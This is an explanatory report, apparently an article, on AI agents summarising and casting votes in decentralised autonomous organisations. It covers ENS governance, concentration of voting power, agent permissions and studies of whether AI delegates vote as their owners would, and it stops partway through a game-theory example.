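# AI agents as decision-makers in decentralised autonomous organisations: control, centralisation and interpretability

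## How a DAO makes decisions and where AI agents enter

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) writes part of its rules into blockchain software and makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep jointly, so that no single one can rewrite it. Most large DAOs manage financial software, such as an exchange or a lending service, and the money it earns. Token holders vote on matters that a company would leave to its managers, such as upgrades and budgets. People can buy and sell these governance tokens much like shares, and each token usually carries one vote.

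Few token holders vote. Since about 2024, developers have offered AI agents as a remedy. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them gather information and take actions. Some summarise proposals for voters, and a few cast votes themselves. One worry is that control of absent holders' votes then passes to whoever chose the agent's model and wrote its instructions. Another is that nobody may be able to tell why the agent voted as it did. How much either matters depends on the DAO's decision-making process and who already controls it.

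### One proposal, from forum to execution

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people register readable names, such as alice.eth, in place of long blockchain addresses. A DAO governs it, and the governance token is also called ENS. Token holders can assign their votes to a delegate, who may be a person or a program. They keep their tokens and can take the votes back at any time. In 2026 the DAO adopted a scheme to reward holders for delegating their votes.

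Blockful, a company that provides governance services to ENS, asked for comments on the scheme in 2025. In January 2026, gov.blockful.eth posted the company's revised plan, *Delegation Incentives Program*, as a "temp check", the ENS term for an informal sounding. The plan offered up to 90,000 ENS over three months, with 90% going to token holders who delegate and 10% to delegates who vote regularly. Holders then voted on Snapshot, a website that collects votes without putting them on the blockchain. No software acts on the result of such a vote. According to the current *Voting Period Bulletin*, it binds the community only "socially".

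Moving money takes another vote, this time on the blockchain itself. avsa.eth, in *Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, put forward an executable proposal, meaning one that contains the actual instructions for a smart contract. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its instructions when set conditions are met. An earlier *Voting Period Bulletin*, from January 2025, lists the rules for the two kinds of vote side by side:

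| | Off-chain vote | On-chain vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to propose | 10,000 ENS | 100,000 ENS |
| Voting period | 5 days | 7 days |
| Quorum | 1 million ENS | 1 million ENS |
| Approval | 50% | 50% |
| Timelock | none | 2 days |

The quorum is the least voting power that must take part for a vote to count. At ENS, votes in favour and abstentions go towards it. The timelock is an enforced delay between approval and execution, which ENS's instructions to proposers still list as two days. During this delay, anyone can read the code that is about to run, and a small Security Council can cancel a malicious proposal. According to the *ENS DAO Term 7 Dashboard*, the council has no wider power to run the DAO.

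The proposal passed. Its code moves 90,000 ENS and 5 ETH (Ethereum's own currency, here to cover transaction fees) out of the treasury, the common fund that only a successful vote can spend. The money goes to a multisig, a wallet that pays out only when several of its keyholders sign. Blockful then prepares a payment list each month, and the stewards who hold the keys send the money. The "autonomous" part of this organisation runs from the vote count to the transfer into the multisig. The process took longer than planned, and Blockful's start date slipped from February to 1 July.

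Paying people to delegate is meant to protect the treasury. An attacker only has to outvote the people who vote, so idle tokens make an attack cheaper. Blockful counted 55 delegates who had voted on at least seven of the last ten on-chain proposals, but only 26 of them had more than ten ENS of voting power, about $100 at the January price. In its simulations, the scenario that uses up all 90,000 ENS raises the cost of capturing the DAO from $11 million to $94 million. Blockful thought this scenario unlikely, because holders would have to delegate about 20% of the circulating supply to active voters.

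### Who holds the votes

In July 2026 ENS voted on a new Security Council. A co-founder had blocked an earlier renewal the month before, as The Defiant reported in *ENS DAO votes to seat new Security Council* (2026). A day into the new vote, voters had cast 712,320 tokens in favour, none against and 66,730 as abstentions. The total of 779,050 had not yet reached the quorum of one million needed for the vote to count.

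The broadest comparison of how concentrated voting power is in DAOs comes from Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They read the governance contract code of 48 active, public DAOs with large treasuries and measured token holdings as of 1 September 2025. In 39 of these DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power.

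Some of that inequality comes from who bought tokens, but Pahari and colleagues trace a good part of it to the rules. Thirty-six of the DAOs require a holder to register a wallet before its tokens can vote. In these DAOs, an average of only 21% of outstanding tokens (those not held by the treasury or still locked up for staff or investors) are registered, and just four DAOs get above half. Exchanges hold many of the unregistered tokens for their customers. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services hold more tokens than all registered voters together. The exchange Binance registered to vote at Uniswap, a trading protocol, in 2022 and withdrew after an outcry, saying it had been a mistake. Binance is also the largest holder at Lido, which has no registration, and the researchers judge its stake big enough to guarantee the outcome of votes.

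Staking has a similar effect. Some DAOs let holders vote only if they lock their tokens away, which stops an attacker from buying votes one day and selling them the next. None of the DAOs with staking had suffered such an attack. But the lock can last four years, and many holders use an intermediary that locks the tokens for them, passes on the profits and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in the DAO of Curve, an exchange. This is a precedent, without AI, for holders handing their votes to a convenient service.

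Delegation, the remedy ENS is paying for, brings in votes that would otherwise go unused, but it can also concentrate them, because a wallet can usually delegate to only one other wallet. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held over five percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the gap was 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the gap was negligible because few people there delegate.

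Newer figures point the same way. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, collected data on 5 October 2026 from 54 DAOs, 52 of which had usable records of delegates. The largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated votes, and the top ten held about 98%. Among the 38 DAOs where the delegates on record could reach the quorum at all, the largest one could do so alone in about two thirds. A quorum met is not a proposal passed, because the delegate still needs a majority, and the researchers are careful to say that the figure shows neither collusion nor capture. It also counts delegate records, not people: one firm may control several addresses. (The numbers are not a later reading of the same gauge that Pahari and colleagues used, since they take only delegated votes as the whole.)

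The evidence on participation is patchier. The blog post *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, citing a 2025 review of empirical research, puts average turnout in most DAOs below 10 to 20%. It adds that when 15% of the token supply votes, an attacker needs only about 7.65% of the supply to win. This is correct if the 15% includes the attacker's tokens, but an attacker would need more than 15% to beat a full 15% voting no. Madhwal and colleagues provide cruder but firmer evidence of disuse. Of the 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a leading website for on-chain votes, 3,234 had ever recorded a proposal, and only 25 of the 54 DAOs in the study's final sample had completed a vote in the past year.

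An AI agent that collects delegations acts as a delegate in the DAO. It can influence decisions without a majority of all tokens. At ENS, one million delegated tokens, 1% of those issued, would let it meet the quorum by itself.

### What an AI agent consists of

On its own, an agent's model can only read and write text. The builder adds instructions, tools, some form of memory and a set of permissions. All of these affect what happens to a vote, so a voter who knows only the model's name knows little about how the agent will handle it.

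People set the model's aims through written instructions. In 2024 Blockful built a prototype for ENS on a test network, where votes have no effect, and described it in *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance*. Whenever a proposal appeared, the program gave the model the proposal, the DAO's constitution and what Blockful called a "bias prompt". One agent's prompt told it to vote with "a strong preference toward funding public goods projects", meaning open-source software that anyone may use. The model answered yes or no and gave a reason. Holders could choose among agents with different biases or write a new one. The agents ran on Blockful's servers.

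Tools let the model fetch a forum thread, post a message or sign a transaction. Memory is whatever carries over from one task to the next, such as a stored conversation or a database of old proposals. Permissions limit what the agent may do, and blockchain software can enforce those limits, which a written instruction cannot do. Regent, a hackathon project that its makers describe on HackQuest's *Regent* page, shows how narrow permissions can be. After the holder signs once, the agent can cast up to a chosen number of votes in a single DAO until a chosen date. It can do nothing else with the wallet, and the holder can end the arrangement with one transaction.

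A formal version of this anatomy appears in Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents and blockchains. They define an agent *a* as five items:

*a* = (*id*, *keys*, *caps*, *M*, *α*)

Here *id* is the agent's address on the blockchain, *keys* are the cryptographic keys it controls, *caps* are its declared capabilities (such as voting), *M* points to the underlying model, and *α* is its level of autonomy (assistive, semi-automatic or automatic). A separate permission rule takes the agent, its proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the rule uses the current state, it can include spending limits and expiry dates.

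The five items do not include instructions, which are the most important component of an agent that votes. Xia and colleagues handle instructions through a separate function, which turns a request in ordinary language into conditions that the blockchain must satisfy afterwards. This works for an order to swap one currency for another at no worse than a given price, but it works badly for "prefer public goods", because no state of the ledger shows whether the agent obeyed. The formal model therefore captures a voting agent's instructions less well than its other components.

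Whoever holds an AI agent's private key can sign votes in its name. The governance platform DeGov runs an AI delegate, and according to DeGov's *FAQs* (2025), the RingDAO team manages that delegate's key. DeGov cites reliability and security as the reasons and plans to look into sharing the key more widely.

### The jobs an agent can have

Summarising is the most common and most modest job for AI in DAOs. At Optimism, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, the software firm bleu used a grant to build a tool that condenses forum threads and GovGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the DAO. GovGPT looks up passages in governance documents and forum posts, and an OpenAI model composes an answer from them. To test it, bleu generated questions and answers with language models and asked members to correct them; one volunteer reported getting through 81 of 231. Bleu acknowledged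 that the early chatbot did poorly, partly because it confused past and present states of affairs. The firm went over budget fixing it before declaring the work complete.

A summariser can influence a vote even when a person casts it, because the person votes on what they believe the proposal to be. Event Horizon, which ran a voting pool at Arbitrum, another such network, said that a small holder who wants to participate fully has to read dozens of comments across half a dozen or more proposals. A holder who reads a four-line digest instead relies on the summariser to select which objections they see.

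Users of x23.ai, a service that summarised discussions across 29 DAOs, ran into this problem early. In the Arbitrum forum thread *X23.ai*, daveytea, an x23 team member, demonstrated a timeline feature using the example of a programme that had "ultimately closed down". A delegate objected that the proposal to close it was five days old and had not gone to a vote. Daveytea replied that the AI summary was correct and that a human had made the mistake by skimming a headline. The delegate accepted this but answered that people have always relied on headlines and that AI tools tend to make that worse. At ENS, the software was at fault. A user pointed out in *Feedback Request: x23.ai* that a summary had presented old technical work as that week's news because someone had added a reply to the thread. Another user in the same discussion had just caught up by hand and found that the summary matched.

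None of these anecdotes shows that a vote came out differently, but they do show how an error could spread. GovGPT's developers fed their forum summaries back into the chatbot as source material, so the chatbot could present a mistake in a summary as fact when answering a question.

Software can also go further and recommend how to vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) presents a research system that takes the web address of a Snapshot proposal, collects the proposal's text, the forum discussion and the course of the voting, and recommends a vote. Its developers ran it on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, and it cast no real votes.

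An agent that drafts proposals can influence what people vote on. The examples are minor. One is Yes or nAI, a hackathon entry that drafts and submits proposals as well as voting on them, according to ETHGlobal's *Yes or nAI* page. The thresholds in the ENS table are a barrier, because an agent would need 100,000 tokens behind it, or a sponsor who has them, to put a binding proposal to a vote.

Once a holder has delegated votes to an agent, it needs no further consent to cast them. DeGov's agent votes this way on live DAOs, and DeGov's *Agent Voting* (2025) describes its method. When a proposal appears, the agent posts a summary on X with a poll. After the poll closes and before the on-chain vote ends, it weighs the poll result at 40%, the comments under the post at 30% and the on-chain votes so far at 30%. It sides with the majority, or abstains if the signals from X and the blockchain conflict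 sharply, and publishes its reasons with a confidence score from 1 to 10. It largely follows other people's opinions, whereas Blockful's agents had opinions written into them. The on-chain share also brings existing inequality into the agent's decision, because those votes are weighted by tokens and a large holder who votes early shifts the tally the agent reads.

Executing decisions is the most powerful role an AI agent can have in a DAO, and the hardest to find in practice. In X-Senate, a demonstration project, five AI agents with assigned roles such as "Guardian" and "Merchant" examine a proposal. Three must approve it before the debate begins, and the system then records the approved decision on a blockchain, according to the project's site. Recording a decision gives agents less power than spending a treasury would. In an on-chain DAO, the smart contract already executes what voters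 approve, so an AI adds something only where a decision leaves room for discretion, especially over money. Agents that hold funds raise separate accountability problems.

### Agents that vote, and tokens that carry votes over AI

Much of what the cryptocurrency business sells as AI governance involves people governing AI projects, rather than AI agents making decisions in a DAO. A project builds an AI product, issues a token, and gives token holders votes on how to run the project. For example, Botto, one of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, is an art-generating program that has no vote itself but whose token holders vote on its pictures.

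The distinction matters for judging scale. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate of $8.6 billion for the market value of blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024, and a catalogue of 306 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. Neither number measures how many agents vote in DAOs. Few such agents are documented. DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?*, which promoted the company's agent to the DAO of IOTA, another blockchain network, named two live uses, one at ENS and one at the Lazy Summer Protocol, a savings product. Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum was the other substantial case.

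An agent can be available without being used. In *ENS DAO is Now Live on DeGov*, Eve invited ENS holders to delegate to the agent but gave no figure for votes it had received. The agent is prominently placed, though. Each DAO on DeGov has a single such agent, which always appears first in the list of delegates, according to DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025).

### What closed and what is still running

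x23.ai shut down on 21 September 2025. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* quotes its explanation, a move towards products with "clearer, repeatable value and healthier unit economics". In March 2026 the much larger Tally followed. Its chief executive, Dennison Bertram, wrote that software for running DAOs could not yet support a company that lives on venture capital. Tally had planned for thousands of protocols with millions of active participants, and they had not come.

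The blog post treats these closures, along with Polkassembly's and the lapse of Event Horizon's mandate, as the collapse of a first wave of AI governance. This somewhat overstates AI's role, since Tally and Polkassembly were mainly places to read proposals and vote. x23 and Tally gave commercial reasons for closing. x23 was looking for a sounder business, and Tally found its market too small. The blog post adds its own explanation, that DAOs resist paying for tools everyone can use. The closures are decent evidence that it is hard to build a business around low participation, but weak evidence about whether AI agents vote well.

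Tally survived. The software company ScopeLift agreed to run the whole service, according to the ZKsync Governance Team's *ScopeLift to Take Over Tally Operations*, and the service was renamed Cactus on 17 June 2026 (Cactus, 2026). Proposals, voting records and treasuries stayed in place because they are stored on the blockchain, and the website only gives access to them. Madhwal and colleagues were still drawing data from the service in October. The scare did prompt some DAOs to consider alternatives. Blockful pointed ENS voters to its own interface. In the thread *Migration to a New Onchain Governance Platform*, Shutter DAO discussed moving to Snapshot's on-chain product while ScopeLift pitched for the work.

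The surviving projects mostly provide basic infrastructure. Snapshot handles 96% of off-chain DAO votes, according to the blog post. Agora and Cactus run on-chain voting, and Agora merged with its rival Boardroom in January 2025. GovGPT was still online in spring 2026, but a one-time grant had paid for it, and bleu earns its income from other clients. The NEAR network funds its governance body, the House of Stake, by issuing 0.5% more of its token each year, so the body doesn't need to find customers. NEAR's roadmap starts with AI assistants, then adds AI delegates and eventually an AI chief executive.

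## Representation: whether an AI delegate votes as its owner would

NEAR wants the AI delegates on its roadmap to be "digital twins", models of individual members that vote as those members would. DeGov's agent, by contrast, votes the same way for everyone who delegates to it. A digital twin has one owner, the token holder whose votes it casts, and is useful only if it votes as that owner would. Some experiments offer evidence on whether it would, though the largest tested something else.

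### The case for a personal delegate

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made the best-known proposal for such delegates. In January 2026 he named privacy and decision fatigue as two core obstacles for DAOs, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*. He wrote that people who must decide something every week start out excited but gradually lose the will to take part or even to stay informed. He thought AI could relieve the fatigue if DAOs used it to support human judgment and did not adopt it at full scale. A month later he posted a fuller plan on X, which Rodrigues (2026) summarised for CoinDesk in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*.

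DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and most people lack the time or skill to master even one of those fields. Buterin proposed that people "use personal LLMs [large language models] to solve the attention problem." Each person's model would learn their preferences from past messages, earlier decisions and stated values. It would vote by itself on routine matters and pass important or ambiguous ones to its owner, according to Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*.

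Generative AI also makes it easy to flood a forum with bad proposals. Buterin's remedy is a "suggestion market", in which AI agents bet on whether the DAO will accept a proposal. Agents earn money on good bets and lose it when they bet on spam. This rewards agents for predicting what the DAO will accept, which helps filter proposals but is a different skill from recognising a good idea.

The plan's privacy measures cover both confidential material and the voter's anonymity. Some decisions depend on confidential material, such as job applications or legal disputes. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance* explains how a personal model could enter a secure environment, read the material and release only its judgment. That environment could be a sealed area of a computer chip or multi-party computation, in which several computers work out a result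 together without seeing one another's inputs. For anonymity, a voter can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet address or their choice. A briber who cannot see the vote has less reason to pay for it, and small holders can no longer copy the votes of large ones.

Buterin calls "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea that produces "slop" while AI is weak and something much worse once it is strong, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

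Personal AI delegates look most promising when compared with how token holders vote now. Most holders either don't vote or rely on a large delegate who knows nothing about them, so even a mediocre model of the owner could represent them better. An AI delegate could also follow its owner's views on each issue, whereas a holder who agrees with a human delegate on grants but not on fees has to accept both positions.

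People who own shares through investment funds have much the same problem, and the most careful version of the argument concerns them. The fund's manager votes on their behalf while knowing little about what they want. Some managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that only 2% of eligible investors did so in a pilot at the fund company Vanguard. They propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns from interviews and survey answers, reports how it voted and why, and accepts corrections. They hope it would also get more investors involved by pointing out the few proposals that touch on something each investor cares about.

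The 2% figure is some evidence that studying a menu of policies is too much to ask of most investors. But a personal model takes more effort to set up than choosing from a menu, so people who won't choose from a list may not sit through an interview either.

Fulay and colleagues also spell out how a fund would add up the results. For investor *i* with preferences *x*ᵢ, the model estimates the probability πᵢ that the investor would support proposal *p*. The fund weights each estimate by the investor's share of the fund, *v*ᵢ, and adds them:

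estimated support = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ πᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *p*)

The fund can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a yes or a no. If a hundred equal investors each have a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, estimated support is 55% without rounding and 100% with it. AI delegates in a DAO that cast ordinary yes-or-no votes have already rounded, so many weak guesses in the same direction would look like a consensus.

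### Protecting human votes instead

BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on a forum for Ethereum research, accepts Buterin's diagnosis but proposes that people cast every vote themselves, under cryptographic protection. AI agents could read but never vote. The system would keep all results encrypted until 20:00, so nobody could follow the crowd or time a vote for effect. The project's developers have not built the system, and they are motivated partly by a contested claim that random number generators around the world deviated from chance during events such as the September 11 attacks.

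The general idea has better support than this project. PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026) compares the private voting tools built on Ethereum, where activity is still public by default. Buterin has endorsed one such protocol, Interfold, which counts votes while they stay encrypted. An ordinary yes-or-no count needs only addition. According to The Defiant, that is all Interfold can do so far, because multiplying encrypted numbers takes too much computation.

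Secret ballots protect voters from pressure and bribery, but they don't help voters who never open the proposal. Under BeTrueCore's design, each participant makes exactly seven decisions a day, which may take one to two hours in total, and turnout in most DAOs is already low. Buterin also wants secret ballots, so the disagreement is about whether people or their personal models should fill them in. If the models turn out not to vote as their owners would, the case for having people vote themselves becomes much stronger, even at low turnout.

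### Agreement, fidelity and quality

The claim that an AI represents its users well can mean at least three things. Its votes may match the outcome, follow what a particular person wants, or be good decisions. Suppose a token holder opposes all spending on marketing, but the DAO approves a marketing budget with 80% of the vote and the campaign later fails. If the holder's AI delegate voted yes, its vote matched the outcome but went against its owner's wishes and was a poor decision.

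Fulay and colleagues list five criteria for a good system of representation. "Individual preference representation" is the extent to which a person's particular values reach the final vote, without the person having to accept a bundle of positions. "Voting preference fidelity" is how accurately the system captures those values and carries them out. "Preference quality" is whether the votes are those people would cast after learning about the proposal and thinking it over. The other two criteria are cost at scale and whether the system keeps people engaged and informed.

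How often a delegate's votes match the outcome doesn't show whether it represents its owner, because a delegate that always voted with the majority would match every outcome but fail to represent any owner in the minority.

A delegate's fidelity to its owner can also conflict with the quality of its votes. Fulay and colleagues hope that models will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge, an idea they take from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it extrapolated volition. But if such a model votes against its owner's known opinion, the owner can't tell from the vote alone whether the model misread them or worked out what they would think after a week of study. Fulay and colleagues suggest showing people the reasoned position and letting them confirm or reject it. This is sensible, but it requires some of the attention that the model was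 supposed to save.

Under a looser standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), an agent represents a person if the group reaches the same result it would have reached with that person taking part. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, treat this work as the closest forerunner of their own. The standard makes sense in a small group seeking consensus, but it is too easy to meet in a DAO, where a small holder's vote almost never changes the result and any agent would therefore almost always pass.

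### What DAO-AI measured

*DAO-AI*, the retrospective simulation from October 2025, is the largest test of an AI voter on real DAO proposals. Researchers at Columbia University and IBM built it on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Three of the eight DAOs it covered (Balancer, Aura and Aave) supplied 72% of the proposals. Routine adjustments to liquidity settings were the largest category, at 23% of proposals.

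The model received the proposal, the debate around it, and data on token prices and deposits. Its instructions were to choose exactly one option, the one that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth". It was to assume that its recommendation could change the result and to treat the running tally as only one piece of information. It also had to look up similar past proposals and count as failures those followed by a fall in token price or deposits. The model then wrote a justification for its choice.

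Nothing in this prompt describes a person. The agent had no owner whose wishes it could get right or wrong, so the study cannot measure fidelity. It measures agreement with the outcome, using several formulas. Write *w*ᵢₚ for the voting power of voter *i* on proposal *p*, and *T*ₚ for all the voting power cast on it. The share that backed the winning option is

*S*ₚ = (Σ *w*ᵢₚ over voters who chose the winner) / *T*ₚ

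and the share that voted the same way as the AI is

*A*ₚ = (Σ *w*ᵢₚ over voters who chose the AI's option) / *T*ₚ

A third measure, *H*ₚ, is the fraction of voters who chose the AI's option, regardless of how many tokens each holds. Suppose two people with 70 tokens between them vote yes and eight people with 30 tokens between them vote no. Yes wins, and *S*ₚ is 0.70. If the AI also votes yes, *A*ₚ is 0.70 but *H*ₚ is only 0.20.

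The researchers scored human voters differently, by the fraction of all the voting power a person had cast across many proposals that went to winning options. They said that the AI was closer to the majority than a typical human if its average *A*ₚ was higher than the median human score. The two scores are not really comparable. A person who always picks the winner scores 1, but an AI that does so scores only the average of *S*ₚ, which was 0.94, so the AI is at a disadvantage. On the other hand, people's own votes help decide which option wins, and a large holder may be on the winning side because of their own tokens, an advantage the simulated AI did not have.

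The main result avoids part of this problem by counting how often each voter chose the winning option. The AI did so in 92.5% of cases and the average human voter in 76.6%. The researchers conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

### How much the 92.5% is worth

In three quarters of these proposals, the winning option received at least 98% of the voting power cast. Anyone who can tell which way a DAO is leaning will match nearly all such outcomes, and approving every proposal may be enough. *DAO-AI* does not compare its agent with a program that does this, or with one that would score close to 100% by copying the leading option just before voting closes.

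The running tally was an obvious suspect, but it explains little. The researchers also ran the agent as of the start of each vote, without the tally or the discussion, and it still matched 91.7% of outcomes. Seeing the later information changed its choice on 134 proposals, for a net gain of about 26 matches. This is a point in the agent's favour, since it was evidently not just copying. It also suggests that the text of a typical proposal is enough to guess the result. (GPT-4o-mini may have come across some of the older votes in its training data, which the researchers did not test.)

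The human figure of 76.6% is less reliable. It covers people who voted at least five times and counts each equally, however many votes they cast. The same paper breaks agreement down by four types of proposal. On the 2,553 yes-or-no proposals that called for a protocol change, humans matched the outcome 94.3% of the time and the AI 99.1%. On the 398 that did not, humans matched it 61.2% of the time and the AI 63.7%. The AI did worse than humans on the 71 proposals with several options and no protocol change, matching the outcome 35.7% of the time against their 42.1%. Weighting the four human figures by the number of proposals gives an average of about 88%, which reduces the AI's lead from 16 percentage points to between four and five.

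| Comparison in *DAO-AI* | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the outcome; humans averaged over regular voters | 92.5% | 76.6% |
| Matches with the outcome; both weighted by number of proposals | 92.5% | 88.1% |
| Average token-weighted alignment | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Matches at the start of voting, without the tally | 91.7% | not reported |
| Matches on contested votes | 54.2% | not reported |

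Representation matters most when people disagree, and the AI did poorly on contested votes, which the researchers defined as those where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power. It matched 54.2% of these 156 votes, which were under 5% of the total, and 58.1% of the 118 that offered a yes-or-no choice. With only 118 votes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so random guessing might have done as well. The researchers write that the agent keeps its advantage over typical human voters under these stricter conditions, but this does not follow, because they give no human figure for contested votes.

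In the 156 contested votes, the winning option had on average only 37% of the voting power, although most of these votes were between yes and no, where the winner would normally have more than half. *DAO-AI* does not discuss this. Abstentions, missed quorums or missing records could each explain it, so some of these votes may not have been close.

In this group of proposals, the AI's choice had the support of 67% of voters on average, but only 45% of voting power. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent stays closer to ordinary voters than to coalitions of large holders when the two disagree. That would be attractive in a DAO where ten wallets hold most of the votes. It also makes agreement with the outcome a strange target, because the outcome on these proposals was often what the large holders wanted. Many models available by late 2026 are stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and they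 might predict large holders' choices better without representing other voters any better.

### Prices and deposits

The researchers also tried to measure quality by comparing the DAO's average token price, and the average total value customers had deposited in its software, in the three days before and after each decision. On yes-or-no proposals calling for a change, the price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the AI supported and 45.7% of those the DAO made. Deposits rose after 51.6% and 51.4%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the agent's choices are "economically valid rather than random".

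The numbers are weaker evidence than this suggests. The AI and the DAO agreed on 99.1% of these proposals, so their rates could hardly have differed. Both rates are also close to a half, which is roughly what one would expect if the decisions had no effect on the price, and a routine change of settings probably has none.

The method cannot assess the AI's choices where the AI and the DAO disagreed, which are the informative cases. If the AI backed an option that lost, the DAO never carried it out, and the later price reflects the option that won. The widest gap in the results goes against the AI. On proposals with several options and no change to the protocol, the price rose after 32.0% of the AI's choices, compared with 47.1% of the DAO's. The researchers quote a range of 46 to 52%, which leaves out the 32.0% figure, though that figure rests on at most 71 proposals and proves little either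 way. The study has no usable evidence yet on whether the AI decides well, and the researchers say they plan to move on to methods that can identify cause and effect.

### Predicting one person's choices

Testing fidelity requires comparing a model's predictions with what particular people want. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026; first appeared in 2024) reports such a test, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers saw pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices.

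The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right between 69% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a simple rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty couldn't predict the choice, the models were still right between 65% and 77% of the time. This supports the idea that a model can predict a person's views on individual issues without relying only on their overall political leaning.

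A delegate that is wrong on almost one choice in four would still be hard to recommend. However, these were small models that are now well out of date, and their task was hard because they were given a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of that volunteer's earlier choices. A real personal delegate would have much more information. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Small and colleagues in which models were given people's earlier votes and accurately predicted their votes on new statements. The predictions were also well calibrated, meaning that the models were right about as often as their stated confidence implied. Buterin's plan depends on this calibration, because a model has to identify the doubtful cases before it can pass them to its owner.

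All six Brazilian models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one, even with the groups balanced in the training data. If a DAO's members all used such models, some would get a less faithful delegate than others and would have no easy way of finding out.

The models did better at estimating the group's views than any one person's. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for more people raised this to about 75%. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, so a DAO could get a reasonably accurate picture of its members' opinions from digital twins that are often wrong about their own owners, provided the errors are not all in the same direction.

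Low and colleagues found signs that AI agents might express more similar opinions when they don't first interview their users about the topic. Their website Habermolt, described in May 2026, lets people's AI agents take part in discussions for them. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes in a memory file and can then join new discussions by itself. By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote by themselves and 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

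A longer memory file did not make agents' opinions more distinct. If anything, agents with more notes about their users wrote slightly more similar opinions. Agents that users brought from outside the site presumably ran on a wider range of models, but this did not help either, and their similarity was 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own view of a topic rather than the user's, which would matter a great deal if many voters relied on similar models. They caution that similarity is only an indirect sign of poor representation, since users of one website may really agree with each other. Also, only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the hope that an agent can learn its owner's values once and then vote for years. Asking the owner about the actual issue seems to work better, but it takes up the owner's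 time.

Owners could in principle catch the mistakes themselves. On Habermolt they can edit everything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but people who use an agent because they lack time are unlikely to spend that time checking it, and Low and colleagues treat the lack of revisions as a serious weakness. Corrections also apply only to future contributions, so the more active an agent has been, the more past opinions its owner may have to find and fix by hand.

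### When delegating to an AI pays

How much people tell their agents may depend on what others tell theirs. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, make a joint decision, and each has a preference that is a point on a line. The AI starts from a default position μ, its idea of what people in general want. If a person with preference θ reveals a share α of their information, the AI is expected to express

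λ(α)·θ + (1 − λ(α))·μ

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. So the AI fills in whatever its owner has left out with its default. Revealing more takes more effort, and revealing everything would take infinite effort. The group's decision is the average of what the two AIs express. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, and their loss is the square of the distance plus the effort.

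In this model, nobody tells the AI everything, so it never represents anyone perfectly. Alice and Bob reveal more, and so have better-informed delegates, when they are on opposite sides of the default, because they are competing over the decision. When they are on the same side, both reveal less because each can rely on the other to pull the decision their way.

In an example using the cost function from the paper's simulations, the AI's default is at 0, Bob is at 1 and Alice is at 3. If both speak for themselves, the decision is 2, the midpoint. If both use an AI, Bob reveals nothing, because Alice's efforts already bring the decision close to him. Alice reveals about 81%, because revealing more isn't worth the effort to her. The decision is then about 1.2, which leaves Bob better off than if both had spoken for themselves, and Alice considerably worse off. Their combined loss from the decision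 rises from 2 to about 3.2.

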